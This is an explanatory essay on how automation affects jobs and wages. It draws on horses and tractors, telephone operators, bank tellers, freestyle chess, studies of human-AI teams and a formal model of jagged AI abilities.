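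A worker can cover the cost of living from work alone only if:

(h / m) × c ≥ s

Here h is how much the worker produces in a day at their best-paid task, m is how much a machine produces in a day at the same task, c is the daily cost of the machine, and s is the worker's daily cost of living. For the horse, (h / m) × c is (8 / 40) × $10, or $2, which is less than its $3 daily cost of living. Comparative advantage does not guarantee that (h / m) × c will be larger than s.

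The formula also shows why cheaper oats could only delay the switch to tractors. If the cost of keeping the horse fell to $1.50 a day, the horse would still be worth using at a tractor price of $10, but not at one below $7.50. Real horses also had to be fed all year, so a horse that worked ten days a year had to earn more than 36 days' keep on each working day.

People whose pay falls below the cost of living may live on savings, family support or government payments, and may keep working for whatever they can get, whereas horses that were no longer worth keeping could be slaughtered. AI could also reduce the cost of living by making goods cheaper. Workers whose pay falls would be able to buy more only if the cost of living fell faster than their pay.

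### Could scarce computing power keep wages high?

The example assumed that farmers could hire unlimited tractors at a fixed price. Noahpinion argues that AI may be different because the world has limited computing power at any time. AI needs computing power and people don't, so each job AI does has an opportunity cost, the value of whatever else that computing power could have done.

In Smith's example, an AI doctor provides an appointment worth $1,000, and a human doctor provides one worth $200. The computing that the AI needs for the appointment could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so it makes sense to use the AI for engineering and have the human see the patient, even though the AI is the better doctor. The scarcity of computing keeps c high in the formula. In a society that AI had made very rich, patients might pay the human doctor well.

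One objection is that computing will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replies that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI's most valuable uses and keeps the opportunity cost of using it elsewhere high. This works only if demand for those uses keeps up with the supply of computing. If all the $2,000 engineering jobs get done, the next unit of computing goes to something less valuable, and eventually to medicine. A high price for computing also gives companies a reason to build more of it.

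Better software could undermine the argument even if computing stays scarce. Suppose programmers cut the computing needed for the medical appointment to a hundredth, but make no similar gain in engineering. The AI doctor then uses computing that could have produced only $20 worth of engineering, and still provides an appointment worth $1,000. A human whose appointments are worth $200 could not compete even by working for free. If engineering also became a hundred times more efficient, the human might keep the job, but only if customers wanted a hundred times as much engineering at the old price.

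Smith accepts that his argument fails if AI and people compete for the same scarce resources. He thinks horses competed with people in this way, because they needed urban land for stables and a great deal of human care. The point about care has good support. Olmstead and Rhode cite a US Department of Agriculture estimate that, in 1944, tractors saved American farmers 760 million hours of looking after animals compared with 1917–21, and a net 940 million hours in the fields. Smith gives less weight to feed because food was getting cheaper, but tractors were part of the reason. American horses and mules ate the crops from 93 million acres in 1915 and from 5 million in 1960, and Olmstead and Rhode conclude that the released land almost certainly lowered farm prices.

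The owners of AI could outbid other people for energy and land, raising the cost of living just as AI reduced what those people's work was worth. Smith expects governments to step in before people starve, by taxing the owners or limiting AI's use of resources. He also thinks chip factories may run short before energy does, because the cost of building one has tended to double every four years. When he reposted the essay two years after first publishing it, he said it could be read as a case for some kind of limit on data centres. His optimism about wages therefore depends more on chip supply and politics than on comparative advantage.

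Even if people always keep a well-paid comparative advantage in some kind of work, the kind of work may change faster than they can retrain. Smith imagines AI taking over medicine for ten years and then moving to more valuable work. Patients would need human doctors again, but by then the medical schools would have declined.

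## Telephone operators and bank tellers

Mechanical switches could do almost everything a telephone operator did on a local call. Cash machines took over only part of a bank teller's job, much as early tractors took over only part of a horse's work and farmers kept horses for the rest. If overlap in tasks predicts displacement, operators should have lost far more jobs than tellers, and until about 2010 they did. The number of tellers in the United States has also fallen steeply since then, but cash machines are probably not the main cause.

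### Operators and the dial

In the early twentieth century, telephone operators connected local calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Most operators were young women. In 1920, about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born women with jobs were operators. Turnover was as high as 40 per cent a year, so roughly one in seven such women born around 1900 worked as an operator at some point.

AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, began replacing local operators with mechanical switches in the late 1910s. When a caller turned the dial, it sent electrical pulses that moved selectors at the exchange to connect the call.

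Telephone companies hired operators for their pleasant voices, legible handwriting, quick arithmetic and patience with irritable customers. The automatic switch had none of these abilities, but it could do nearly all of the task of connecting local calls. It did not need to talk to callers because they now did part of the work themselves by dialing. Anyone judging by overlap in abilities would have wrongly concluded that operators' jobs were safe.

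Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, measured the effect on jobs by comparing cities. AT&T's regional companies usually converted a city of up to 100,000 people to dial service all at once, in a "cutover" that took a few minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the cutovers in 261 such cities from company records and newspaper articles, then compared changes in women's employment there with changes in about 2,600 cities that still had no dial service in 1940.

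The timing of each city's switch to dial was partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, waited until 1939. Larger cities tended to switch sooner, so the economists adjusted for city size. They also found that employment had followed similar trends in earlier- and later-switching cities before the change. This is much better evidence than most studies of automation can offer, because we know which machine was introduced, when, and whose work it did.

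After a cutover, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. Companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies. These tasks were more complex, and experienced women did most of them. White, American-born women aged 16 to 25 made up 68.5 per cent of the telephone industry's operators in 1920 and 27.8 per cent in 1940. Autor and Thompson found that accounting clerks similarly lost the easier part of their work and kept the part that needed training.

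The job losses did not show up in national figures for a decade. The telephone industry employed 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, although almost a third of AT&T's telephones had dial service by then. The network was growing so fast that new jobs in other places outnumbered the jobs lost to cutovers to dial. The total fell only in the 1930s, to 153,000 in 1940, when 60 per cent of AT&T's telephones were on dial.

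### Operators who lost their jobs, and women who never became operators

To find out what happened to individual operators, Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 of them from one census to the next, ten years later. Historians can rarely do this for women of the period, because most changed their names when they married, so the economists used family trees that genealogists had posted online. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood.

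Operators whose city switched to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third. Among those over 25, the switch also reduced the chance of having any job by about 7 percentage points. Operators who stayed in work were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than those of comparable operators in other cities. These averages probably understate the harm to women who wanted a career at the switchboard, because many operators would have left within ten years anyway.

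In a survey that the US Women's Bureau published in 1933, 78 displaced operators described their situation a year after losing their jobs. The telephone company had rehired 18 of them, and 33 had found work in other industries. Many had been unemployed in between and were earning less than before.

Women who reached working age after a cutover did better. The share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job didn't fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, who earned about as much as operators, or took restaurant jobs, which paid less. The youngest mainly took restaurant jobs.

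The finding about total employment is less certain than the one about operators. The estimate for total employment is a rise of 0.03 percentage points with a standard error of 0.43, so a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs is still possible. The wage data are even weaker, since they come from a single year and are consistent with a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

Cheaper telephone service does not explain why young women kept finding work. Telephone companies usually raised their rates after a cutover to dialling, using the cost of the new equipment to justify the increase to regulators. Dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. So the productivity effect, in which automation creates work by making a product cheaper, was nearly absent. The new switching equipment needed technicians, but almost all of them were men.

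Feigenbaum and Gross think employers instead found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer wanted. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might have hired a stenographer to take notes on patients. This explanation fits the reinstatement effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, although Feigenbaum and Gross reached it partly by ruling out others. The new hiring also depended on a healthy economy, and young women's employment did fall after a cutover in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest.

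### Why AT&T took until 1978

Inventors had developed mechanical switching by the early 1890s, but AT&T did not convert its last telephones to it until 1978. For most of that time, the company kept paying women to connect local calls, even though a machine could do it.

One reason was that call switching was tied to nearly every other activity in AT&T's business (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). The company could not automate it until it had adapted both the machines and its own operations. A single cutover to automatic switching took two or three years to prepare. The local company had to win regulators' approval, give customers new telephones, and draw up new numbers and directories.

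The other reason was that machines were profitable only in larger markets. An exchange with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible pairs of callers, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million. As networks grew, calls passed through more operators, and each operator had to learn more switchboard positions. In a small town, a few operators at one switchboard remained cheaper than machines. In 1917, AT&T's engineers recommended mechanical switching for big cities and manual operation for small ones. The Depression then slowed investment, and a wartime shortage of copper stopped it.

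In 1917, a forecaster could have used overlap in tasks to predict which workers would lose their jobs and roughly what share of them would. But a forecaster could have made the same prediction 25 years earlier, when almost nobody was about to lose a job, and could not have used overlap to predict that women over 25 would suffer more than those just leaving school.

### Tellers and the cash machine

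A branch of Chemical Bank on Long Island installed the first US cash machine in 1969, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). There were about 100,000 machines by 1990 and 400,000 by 2015. The machines paid out cash and took deposits, two of the most common tasks tellers did. In 2011, President Obama cited them as an example of how businesses had learned to operate with fewer workers.

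Yet tellers had not become scarcer. Bessen (2015) explains in *Toil and Technology* that the number of tellers needed to run a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent.

On Bessen's figures for urban markets, a city with 100 branches and 2,000 tellers in 1988 would have had 143 branches and 1,859 tellers by 2004, a 7 per cent fall in teller jobs. To keep all 2,000 jobs, the banks would have needed 154 branches. The figures therefore explain why teller jobs did not collapse, but they do not explain an increase.

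The number of US tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School. Much of that growth happened before cash machines were common. The economics site Econlife cites 500,000 tellers in 1985 and 527,000 in 2002, a rise of 5 per cent, while the number of machines grew from 60,000 to 352,000. Total US employment grew by more than a quarter over those years, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce. *Why Computers Don't Replace Workers* (2016), a summary of Bessen's research by the think tank ITIF, gives a much faster growth rate of 2 per cent a year as the machines spread. There is good evidence that cash machines did not wipe out tellers, but only weak evidence that they created many teller jobs.

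It is also hard to know how many branches banks would have opened without cash machines, because in 1994 Congress made it much easier for banks to open branches in other states. Bessen has no comparison like Lawrence and Lowell, where the machine arrived at different times for reasons unrelated to demand. Without cash machines, the same rush to open branches might have created even more teller jobs, or the branches might have been too expensive to open.

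Bessen also argues that the rest of the teller's job became more valuable. As tellers spent less time counting cash, banks had them get to know customers, particularly small businesses, and sell financial products that were profitable for the bank. This resembles the second half of the claim about AI, that machines raise the value of the human work they do badly. But the cash machine's inability to sell loans helped tellers only because banks wanted to sell more loans and gave that work to tellers.

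In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) found that US occupations that used computers had grown faster than others since 1980, even when the work was highly routine. But they grew partly at the expense of other occupations. Desktop publishing, for instance, increased the number of graphic designers and reduced the number of typographers. A worker can therefore lose a job to someone in another occupation who uses a computer, even if nobody has built a machine to do that worker's tasks.

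### How much more must people buy?

Whether automation adds or removes jobs in an industry depends on how much sales rise when prices fall. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 1 means that a 1 per cent fall in price raises sales by about 1 per cent.

Suppose a machine cuts the labour in each unit of a product by 60 per cent, and the price falls by 60 per cent too. Each unit now takes 0.4 times as much labour, so output must rise to 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 times its old level, to keep employment the same. If the elasticity is a constant ε, then:

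output = 2.5^ε

employment = 0.4 × 2.5^ε

Both are multiples of their old levels.

| Elasticity | Output | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.95 | 1.58 |

Employment stays level at an elasticity of 1. The machine's overlap with the worker is the same in every row, but employment falls by more than a third in one row and grows by more than half in another.

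Assuming that the price falls by the same percentage as labour per unit of output understates the risk to jobs. If wages are only half of a firm's costs, a 60 per cent cut in labour per unit allows a price cut of 30 per cent, even if the machine is free. Output still has to rise to 2.5 times its original level to keep employment unchanged, which now requires a price elasticity of demand of about 2.6. If the firm keeps its savings, or raises prices as the telephone companies did, there is no price cut to create new demand.

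Bessen reports that nineteenth-century power looms removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, but demand for cloth grew fast enough that the number of factory weaving jobs increased. Each yard now took a fiftieth of the labour, so factories had to produce more than 50 times as much cloth to employ more weavers. In a column for the World Economic Forum (2016), Bessen attributes the growth in demand to competition, which pushed down the price of cloth, and to demand being highly elastic. Late in the century, weavers' wages also rose sharply compared with other workers', because each weaver had to coordinate several looms and that skill became valuable.

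Growing populations and incomes must account for some of the extra demand. The count also covers only factories, so it leaves out people who lost work weaving by hand at home.

Weaving jobs did not keep growing. In later research, Bessen argued that demand for cloth had become saturated. When cloth was expensive, people owned few clothes, so they bought many more when prices fell. Once they had full wardrobes, further price cuts did little to increase sales. Employment in American cotton mills eventually shrank as machines kept improving, and imports later reduced it further.

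This can happen even if the technology improves at a constant rate. For example, in a made-up household, labour is the only cost, at $1 an hour, and each improvement in the loom cuts the labour needed by 60 per cent.

| Hours of labour per yard | Price per yard | Yards bought in a year | Hours of weaving work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10.00 | 2 | 20 |
| 4 | $4.00 | 8 | 32 |
| 1.6 | $1.60 | 12 | 19.2 |

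After the first improvement, the household buys four times as much cloth, so weavers gain work. After the second, it buys only one and a half times as much, so they lose more work than they gained. Someone who saw only the first improvement would have concluded that better looms help weavers.

### The phone and the bank branch

The number of bank tellers had been falling for years by 2019, but people who argue that AI will not destroy jobs still often mention cash machines. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (October 2019) presented tellers as workers whose jobs had survived the success of the machine designed to replace them. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, described AI and jobs as "still in an ATM phase".

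The US government counted 502,700 tellers in 2016 and expected 41,700 of those jobs, or 8 per cent, to disappear by 2026. By 2025 the number of tellers had fallen by a third to 339,200, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*. That is about four times the expected loss, in nine years rather than ten. If the Michigan figure for 2010 is comparable, more than two-fifths of teller jobs were lost between 2010 and 2025.

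A popular explanation is that mobile phones reduced the number of teller jobs, which cash machines had not done. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers per branch, but they also made branches cheaper to run, which helped to increase the number of branches. Mobile banking reduces the number of branches, because customers who can pay bills, move money and deposit a cheque by photographing it have little reason to visit. Tellers then have fewer chances to sell them loans. When a bank closes a branch with 13 tellers, all 13 jobs go, including the tasks that no machine can do.

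Phone banking also means that higher demand can't save tellers' jobs the way it saved weavers' jobs. Each extra yard of cloth still needed a little of a weaver's time, so enough extra yards could make up for the labour saved. Each new bank branch still needed 13 tellers. But a transfer made on a phone needs no teller, so banks could process a thousand times as many transfers without hiring one. Dial telephones had the same effect on local operators, since additional local calls created no work at the switchboard. Higher demand can make up for a 98 per cent cut in the labour a product needs, but not for the removal of all of it, however elastic demand is.

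Mobile banking was probably a major cause of the decline in teller jobs, though the evidence doesn't show that it was the only one, and its share is hard to estimate. The timing fits, and official forecasters had already blamed online and mobile banking for branch closures in their 2016 projection. But banks also merged after the 2008 financial crisis, low interest rates made deposits less profitable, and shoppers switched from cash to cards. No city switched to mobile banking all at once, so we lack the kind of comparison that makes the evidence on telephone operators so strong.

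Bank tellers are a difficult case for predicting displacement from task overlap. A cash machine resembles a teller more closely than a phone does, because it can count out banknotes, yet phones seem to have reduced teller employment more. One could instead compare tellers with all the available machines together. Cash machines handle the notes and phones handle most of the rest, so together they now cover nearly everything in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' short description of the job, which is to process routine transactions such as cashing cheques and depositing money. On that measure, overlap increased and employment eventually fell, as one would expect if overlap predicts displacement. But a forecaster in 1990 would have had to foresee that customers would stop visiting branches, which studying tellers' work at the counter would not have revealed.

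The same description doesn't mention selling, but it is too brief to show how tellers divide their time. Their median pay in 2025 was $43,030, compared with $50,980 for all occupations, so any increase in the value of their remaining skills has not made the job well paid. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of tellers to fall by another 13.2 per cent by 2035, to 294,500, while total US employment grows by 3.5 per cent. Its 2016 forecast greatly overestimated the number of tellers, and the new one could too.

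## Chess players and chess engines

Chess players faced one steadily improving machine, whereas cash machines and phones did different parts of bank tellers' work. Over about 30 years, chess programs, known as engines, went from losing to masters, to being useful partners for them, to needing no human help during a game. Chess games have clear results, so we can date these changes better than we could in an office.

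Players and engines both have Elo ratings, which predict future results from past ones. If one side's rating is D points higher than the other's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

### From opponent to partner

In 1985, Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at the same time in Hamburg and beat them all. As world champion, he narrowly won a match against IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1996, then lost the rematch in 1997. Kasparov (2010) explains in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that engines were strong where people were weak, and vice versa. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million moves a second, while grandmasters relied on intuition and long-term plans. He thought a person and an engine together might play better chess than either alone.

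In 1998, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a computer. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the computer had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The sample is small, but it suggests that an engine can improve both players' chess while substituting for the skill that made one of them better.

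In 2005, the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of players and computers. According to Kasparov, teams of people and engines dominated even the strongest engines playing alone. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. But the winners were two American amateurs with three computers, who finished ahead of grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their success to their skill at getting the computers to analyze the right positions deeply.

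*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013) used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves from eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. It compared 850 performances by freestyle entrants with about as many by engines alone from the same years. Freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's choice of move most often. But when performances were ranked by average error size, freestyle entrants did slightly worse than engines alone. The evidence that teams played better than engines alone in those years is therefore good but not conclusive.

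### When human advice stopped helping

In *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), the economist Tyler Cowen listed what a person could add to a chess engine's play. A person could steer the engine towards promising moves, manage its time and set traps for a known opponent. When two engines disagreed, the person could have both analyse the position further. As engines improved, most of these contributions became harder to make, and people had to search deeper to find serious disagreements between engines.

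How much a person could add also depended on the time available. In games lasting a minute or less, people had been useless for some time. At 90 minutes a game, the best teams had beaten engines in about 2008, but by 2013 some players thought the teams no longer did. With a day per move, people still helped.

A tournament the next year tested the 90-minute case. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reports that after 18 of 29 rounds, teams had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59 of their 96 games against engines alone. The teams had played White more often, which is an advantage. With both colours weighted equally, they scored about 54 per cent, equivalent to a lead of about 30 rating points. Even that could have been luck, since a gap this large would have appeared about one time in ten if wins and losses had been equally likely. The teams also had no lead over a private engine running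 on unusually powerful computers, winning four games, losing four and drawing 22.

By 2017, teams of humans and engines had lost their lead over engines playing alone. Ozymandias, one of the players in another large tournament, posted the standings after 20 rounds in a series of forum posts, *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. Two engines led with 11.5 points each, the best teams had 11, and an engine went on to win. So at this speed of play, human help probably stopped making a measurable difference some time between 2008 and 2017.

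*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who goes further and argues that a person soon becomes a liability to the engine. Gwern put the useful life of teams of a person and an engine, which players call "centaurs", at barely a decade in chess and a year at best in the board game Go. The 2017 standings don't show that people did harm, since the best teams scored about as well as the best engines. But nearly nine in ten games ended in draws, which left little room for good or bad advice to show in the results.

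A commenter objected that we can't generalise from games with fixed rules and no hidden information to all human work. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had made the same generalisation when the lesson was encouraging. I think the objection is right about timing, because we can't infer from chess how long a partnership between people and AI would last in medicine or law.

But chess shows that people and AI can stop complementing each other even while their abilities still differ. Engines still chose moves very differently from people, but they became good enough that people could no longer find better ones.

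People continued to improve on engines' play for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to choose a move and the main federation allows engines. In *Talking modern correspondence chess*, Nastasio (2018) interviewed Wolff Morrow, one of the top ten US players, who was still using a computer from 2008. Morrow made the engine examine moves that neither he nor the engine had considered, and searched opponents' old games for weaknesses. But draws were becoming more common, and he expected players would soon be able to avoid losing altogether. Some players now call the correspondence world championship pointless because they think only a mistake in entering a move can decide a game.

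### Skill at chess and skill with an engine

The amateurs' victory in 2005 raises the question of whether good chess players were also good at using engines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) followed the same people through three kinds of tournament. In ordinary tournaments they played unaided, and in mixed ones they could consult an engine at any time. In engine tournaments a person selected and adjusted the engine, which then chose every move. The sample had 112 players and 3,281 tournaments between 2000 and 2017. The main comparisons used 4,929 ordinary games, 905 mixed games and 122 engine games.

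In ordinary chess, a rating 183 points higher (one standard deviation) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In mixed games, a higher player rating had no detectable effect on the chance of winning and only slightly reduced the chance of losing. The engine's rating had no detectable effect either, probably because anyone could get a strong engine free or cheaply.

The human player still affected results in mixed tournaments. A past record in them one standard deviation higher raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points. Krakowski and colleagues found no relationship between this skill and a player's ordinary rating. In engine tournaments the relationship was slightly negative, but that estimate rests on only 84 games. Both estimates compare players with themselves at other times, so they are a weak test of whether strong players do better than weak ones.

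The winners' backgrounds also support this. The researchers traced 12 of the 20 people who had won mixed or engine tournaments. Ten had studied computing or data science, and only six had an official chess rating. Those six had an average rating of 1,994, just below expert level.

The absence of the best chess players from mixed games may explain some of the later results. But in 2005 the average rating in mixed games was 2,462, close to the 2,487 in ordinary games, and the findings held in the data from 2005 to 2008 alone. So even though engines complemented human work in general, they made the grandmaster's main skill less valuable and gave an advantage to people who were good with software. Bessen found a similar pattern in desktop publishing, which created work for graphic designers and took it from typographers.

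### Teams outside chess

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Average difference |
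|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. An employer who only compared workers with and without AI would see an improvement, and could miss that the AI did better by itself. Whether the worker is worth keeping would then depend on costs as well as accuracy.

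Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They describe an experiment in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on two tasks. Working alone, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy. With the AI they reached 69 per cent, which was still worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

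If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, both would be wrong on about 12 per cent of the reviews (0.27 × 0.45) and 5 per cent of the birds (0.27 × 0.19). Someone who always knew which to believe would then score 88 per cent on reviews and 95 per cent on birds. People got most of that possible gain on birds and none on reviews, so making different mistakes helps only if someone can tell whether the person or the AI is wrong.

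Freestyle chess teams did better than this pattern would predict. In 2005 they beat engines that were already stronger than nearly all their human members. The teams had more than an hour for each game, several engines to compare and a lot of practice. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person simply made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The average effect in those three was positive, but too uncertain to rule out a negative effect.

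The type of task mattered too. Teams did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone when choosing between fixed options, but 0.19 better when creating something, such as text or an image. That gain could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Results also varied greatly between experiments, all of which predate the AI models of 2025 and 2026. If the pattern still holds, adding a person will make the result worse on more tasks as AI improves.

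### Why people still pay to watch chess

Engines now play far better than any person. *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* (Jacobs) puts Stockfish's rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best player in history. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 800 points lower would score about one point per 100 games. The comparison is rough because engines get their ratings by playing other engines.

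Yet professional chess has survived. Stafford reports in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that more people play than ever before and that the human world championship has larger audiences than it used to. Engines have their own tournaments, but these have not replaced the human ones. In *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?*, Wilkenfeld describes an engine tournament that fans could watch online.

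Engines have not replaced professional chess players because spectators want to see people compete. They care whether Carlsen will crack under pressure, just as concertgoers care who is singing. An engine overlaps completely with Carlsen in finding good moves, but hardly at all in providing what his audience pays for. In freestyle chess, by contrast, it did not matter who found a good move, so people were no longer needed once engines could find the moves alone.

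Engines also help professionals prepare. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied the gradual spread of early chess computers and found that players improved by training with them. The computers were an imperfect substitute for human training partners, who were scarce, because they didn't make typically human mistakes that players could learn to exploit. The same computer could therefore help a tournament player and take work from someone paid to play practice games.

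Human chess also needs rules that keep engines out. Morrow says that websites that ban engines are full of cheats, and spectators don't want to watch two people secretly copying engines.

This kind of demand may not support many jobs. Millions of people can watch the same two players, so a larger audience may make the stars richer without creating many more professionals. Chess also owes some of its recent popularity to online streaming and the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*, and other work can't count on similar publicity. And customers often don't care who does the work. The bookkeeping firm's clients probably wouldn't pay extra to have a person type in their invoices.

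## A model of wages when AI is uneven

In freestyle chess, a person was useful to the team only while they could improve on the engine's moves. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) applies a similar idea to wages. It models an economy with jagged AI, which is better than people in one ability and worse in another, and derives how wages change when the AI improves in either. The result depends on whether a person and a machine that each know half of a solution can combine the halves.

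### Problems with two kinds of difficulty

In the model, output comes from solving problems. Each problem has two difficulties, x₁ and x₂, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the bookkeeping firm, x₁ might be how much accounting a disputed bill requires and x₂ how much tact. A person's knowledge is a pair of numbers, h = (h₁, h₂), and a machine's is m = (m₁, m₂). Anyone working alone solves a problem only if they know enough in both dimensions. Each solved problem yields one unit of output, with no credit for partial solutions.

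F(a, b) is the share of problems that someone with knowledge (a, b) can solve alone. If the two difficulties are independent and evenly spread, F(a, b) is a × b. A person with knowledge (0.5, 0.6) then solves 30 per cent of problems, and a machine with knowledge (0.9, 0.3) solves 27 per cent. Their success rates are close, but most of the problems that either can solve are too hard for the other. The economists measure overlap in abilities by taking the lower score in each dimension, here (0.5, 0.3), which they call the knowledge overlap, h∧m. F(h∧m), the share of problems that both could solve alone, is 15 per cent.

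A firm can consist of one person, one machine, or a team. In a team, one side attempts the problems and passes the ones it can't solve to the other. Each problem passed on takes up a fraction c of the helper's working time, even if the helper can't solve it either. The firm can't send each problem straight to whoever can solve it, because the knowledge is tacit, meaning that a person or machine has to look at a problem to find out whether they can solve it.

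Machines are abundant, so after every person has as many as they can use, some are left to work alone. A machine working alone produces F(m), so that is the price of hiring a machine. Competition between firms removes any profit, so people receive whatever their team produces beyond the cost of its machines.

### Whole and partial solutions

Suppose settling a bill takes both accounting knowledge and tact, and a machine has only the knowledge while a person has only the tact. Whether they can settle it together depends on how they communicate, and Ide and Talamàs compare two extremes.

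With additive communication, the helper can only hand over a complete solution. This team fails, because neither side has one. The success rate is the share of problems that at least one side can solve alone:

F(h) + F(m) − F(h∧m)

The last term removes the problems that the first two terms count twice. For the person and machine above, the success rate is 0.30 + 0.27 − 0.15, or 42 per cent.

With superadditive communication, the two sides can combine partial solutions. The team succeeds if, in each dimension, at least one of them knows enough. Taking the higher score in each dimension gives h∨m, here (0.9, 0.6), and the success rate is:

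F(h∨m)

That is 54 per cent. The extra 12 percentage points are problems that neither side could solve alone.

One person can get a whole answer from another, as when a doctor asks a colleague for a second opinion, or two people can combine partial answers, as when someone who knows the tax rules and someone who knows the client draft a letter to that client together. The distinction disappears if one side is better in both dimensions, because the weaker side then has nothing to add to the stronger side's solution.

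### What people earn

Call the team's success rate Φ. If machines attempt the problems and a person helps them, the wage is:

w = (1/c) × (Φ − F(m)) / (1 − F(m))

The machine cannot solve a share 1 − F(m) of all problems. A person can solve some of these, which make up a share Φ − F(m) of all problems. The fraction (Φ − F(m))/(1 − F(m)) is therefore the chance that a person can solve a problem when the machine requests help, and 1/c is the number of requests a person can handle.

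If people attempt the problems and machines help them, the wage is:

w = Φ − c × (1 − F(h)) × F(m)

The person produces Φ, asks for help on a share 1 − F(h) of problems, and pays for the machine time each request uses. Someone who works alone earns F(h). Because firms compete for workers, each person earns the highest of the three amounts.

Suppose each request for help takes half of a helper's time (c = 0.5), and partial solutions can be combined. The machine at (0.9, 0.3) gets stuck on 73 per cent of problems. The person can rescue 27 per cent of all problems, or about 37 per cent of those on which the machine gets stuck. A person who handles two requests therefore earns 0.74, compared with 0.45 for attempting problems and asking the machine for help, and 0.30 for working alone.

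If the machine's tact improves from 0.3 to 0.5, still below the person's 0.6, it gets stuck on 55 per cent of problems. The person can solve some of these, but they make up only 9 per cent of all problems. People would earn 0.33 by helping machines, but they can earn 0.38 by attempting the problems themselves and consulting the machine. The wage has almost halved, although people have lost no ability and the machine has not surpassed them in any additional skill.

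The table repeats the calculation for additive communication, and for people who know much less accounting.

| People's knowledge | Do partial solutions combine? | Wage with AI at (0.9, 0.3) | Wage with AI at (0.9, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.6) | Yes | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| (0.5, 0.6) | No | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| (0.1, 0.6) | Yes | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| (0.1, 0.6) | No | 0.17 | 0.25 |

If partial solutions combine, people who know little accounting at first earn the same 0.74 as people who know more, because AI supplies the accounting for both. Kasparov had a similar experience when he and Topalov both used computers to calculate tactics. If only whole solutions count, accounting knowledge is worth much more, and the same improvement in AI lowers one group's wage and raises the other's.

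### Progress where AI leads and where it lags

In the model, labour income never falls when AI improves in the dimension where it is already ahead. If the machine's accounting improves from 0.9 to 1 while its tact stays at 0.3, the first group's wage rises from 0.74 to 0.86 when partial solutions combine, and from 0.41 to 0.43 when they don't. The machine stops asking about problems that involve very difficult accounting, which people couldn't have helped with anyway, so people are more likely to be able to answer the requests that remain.

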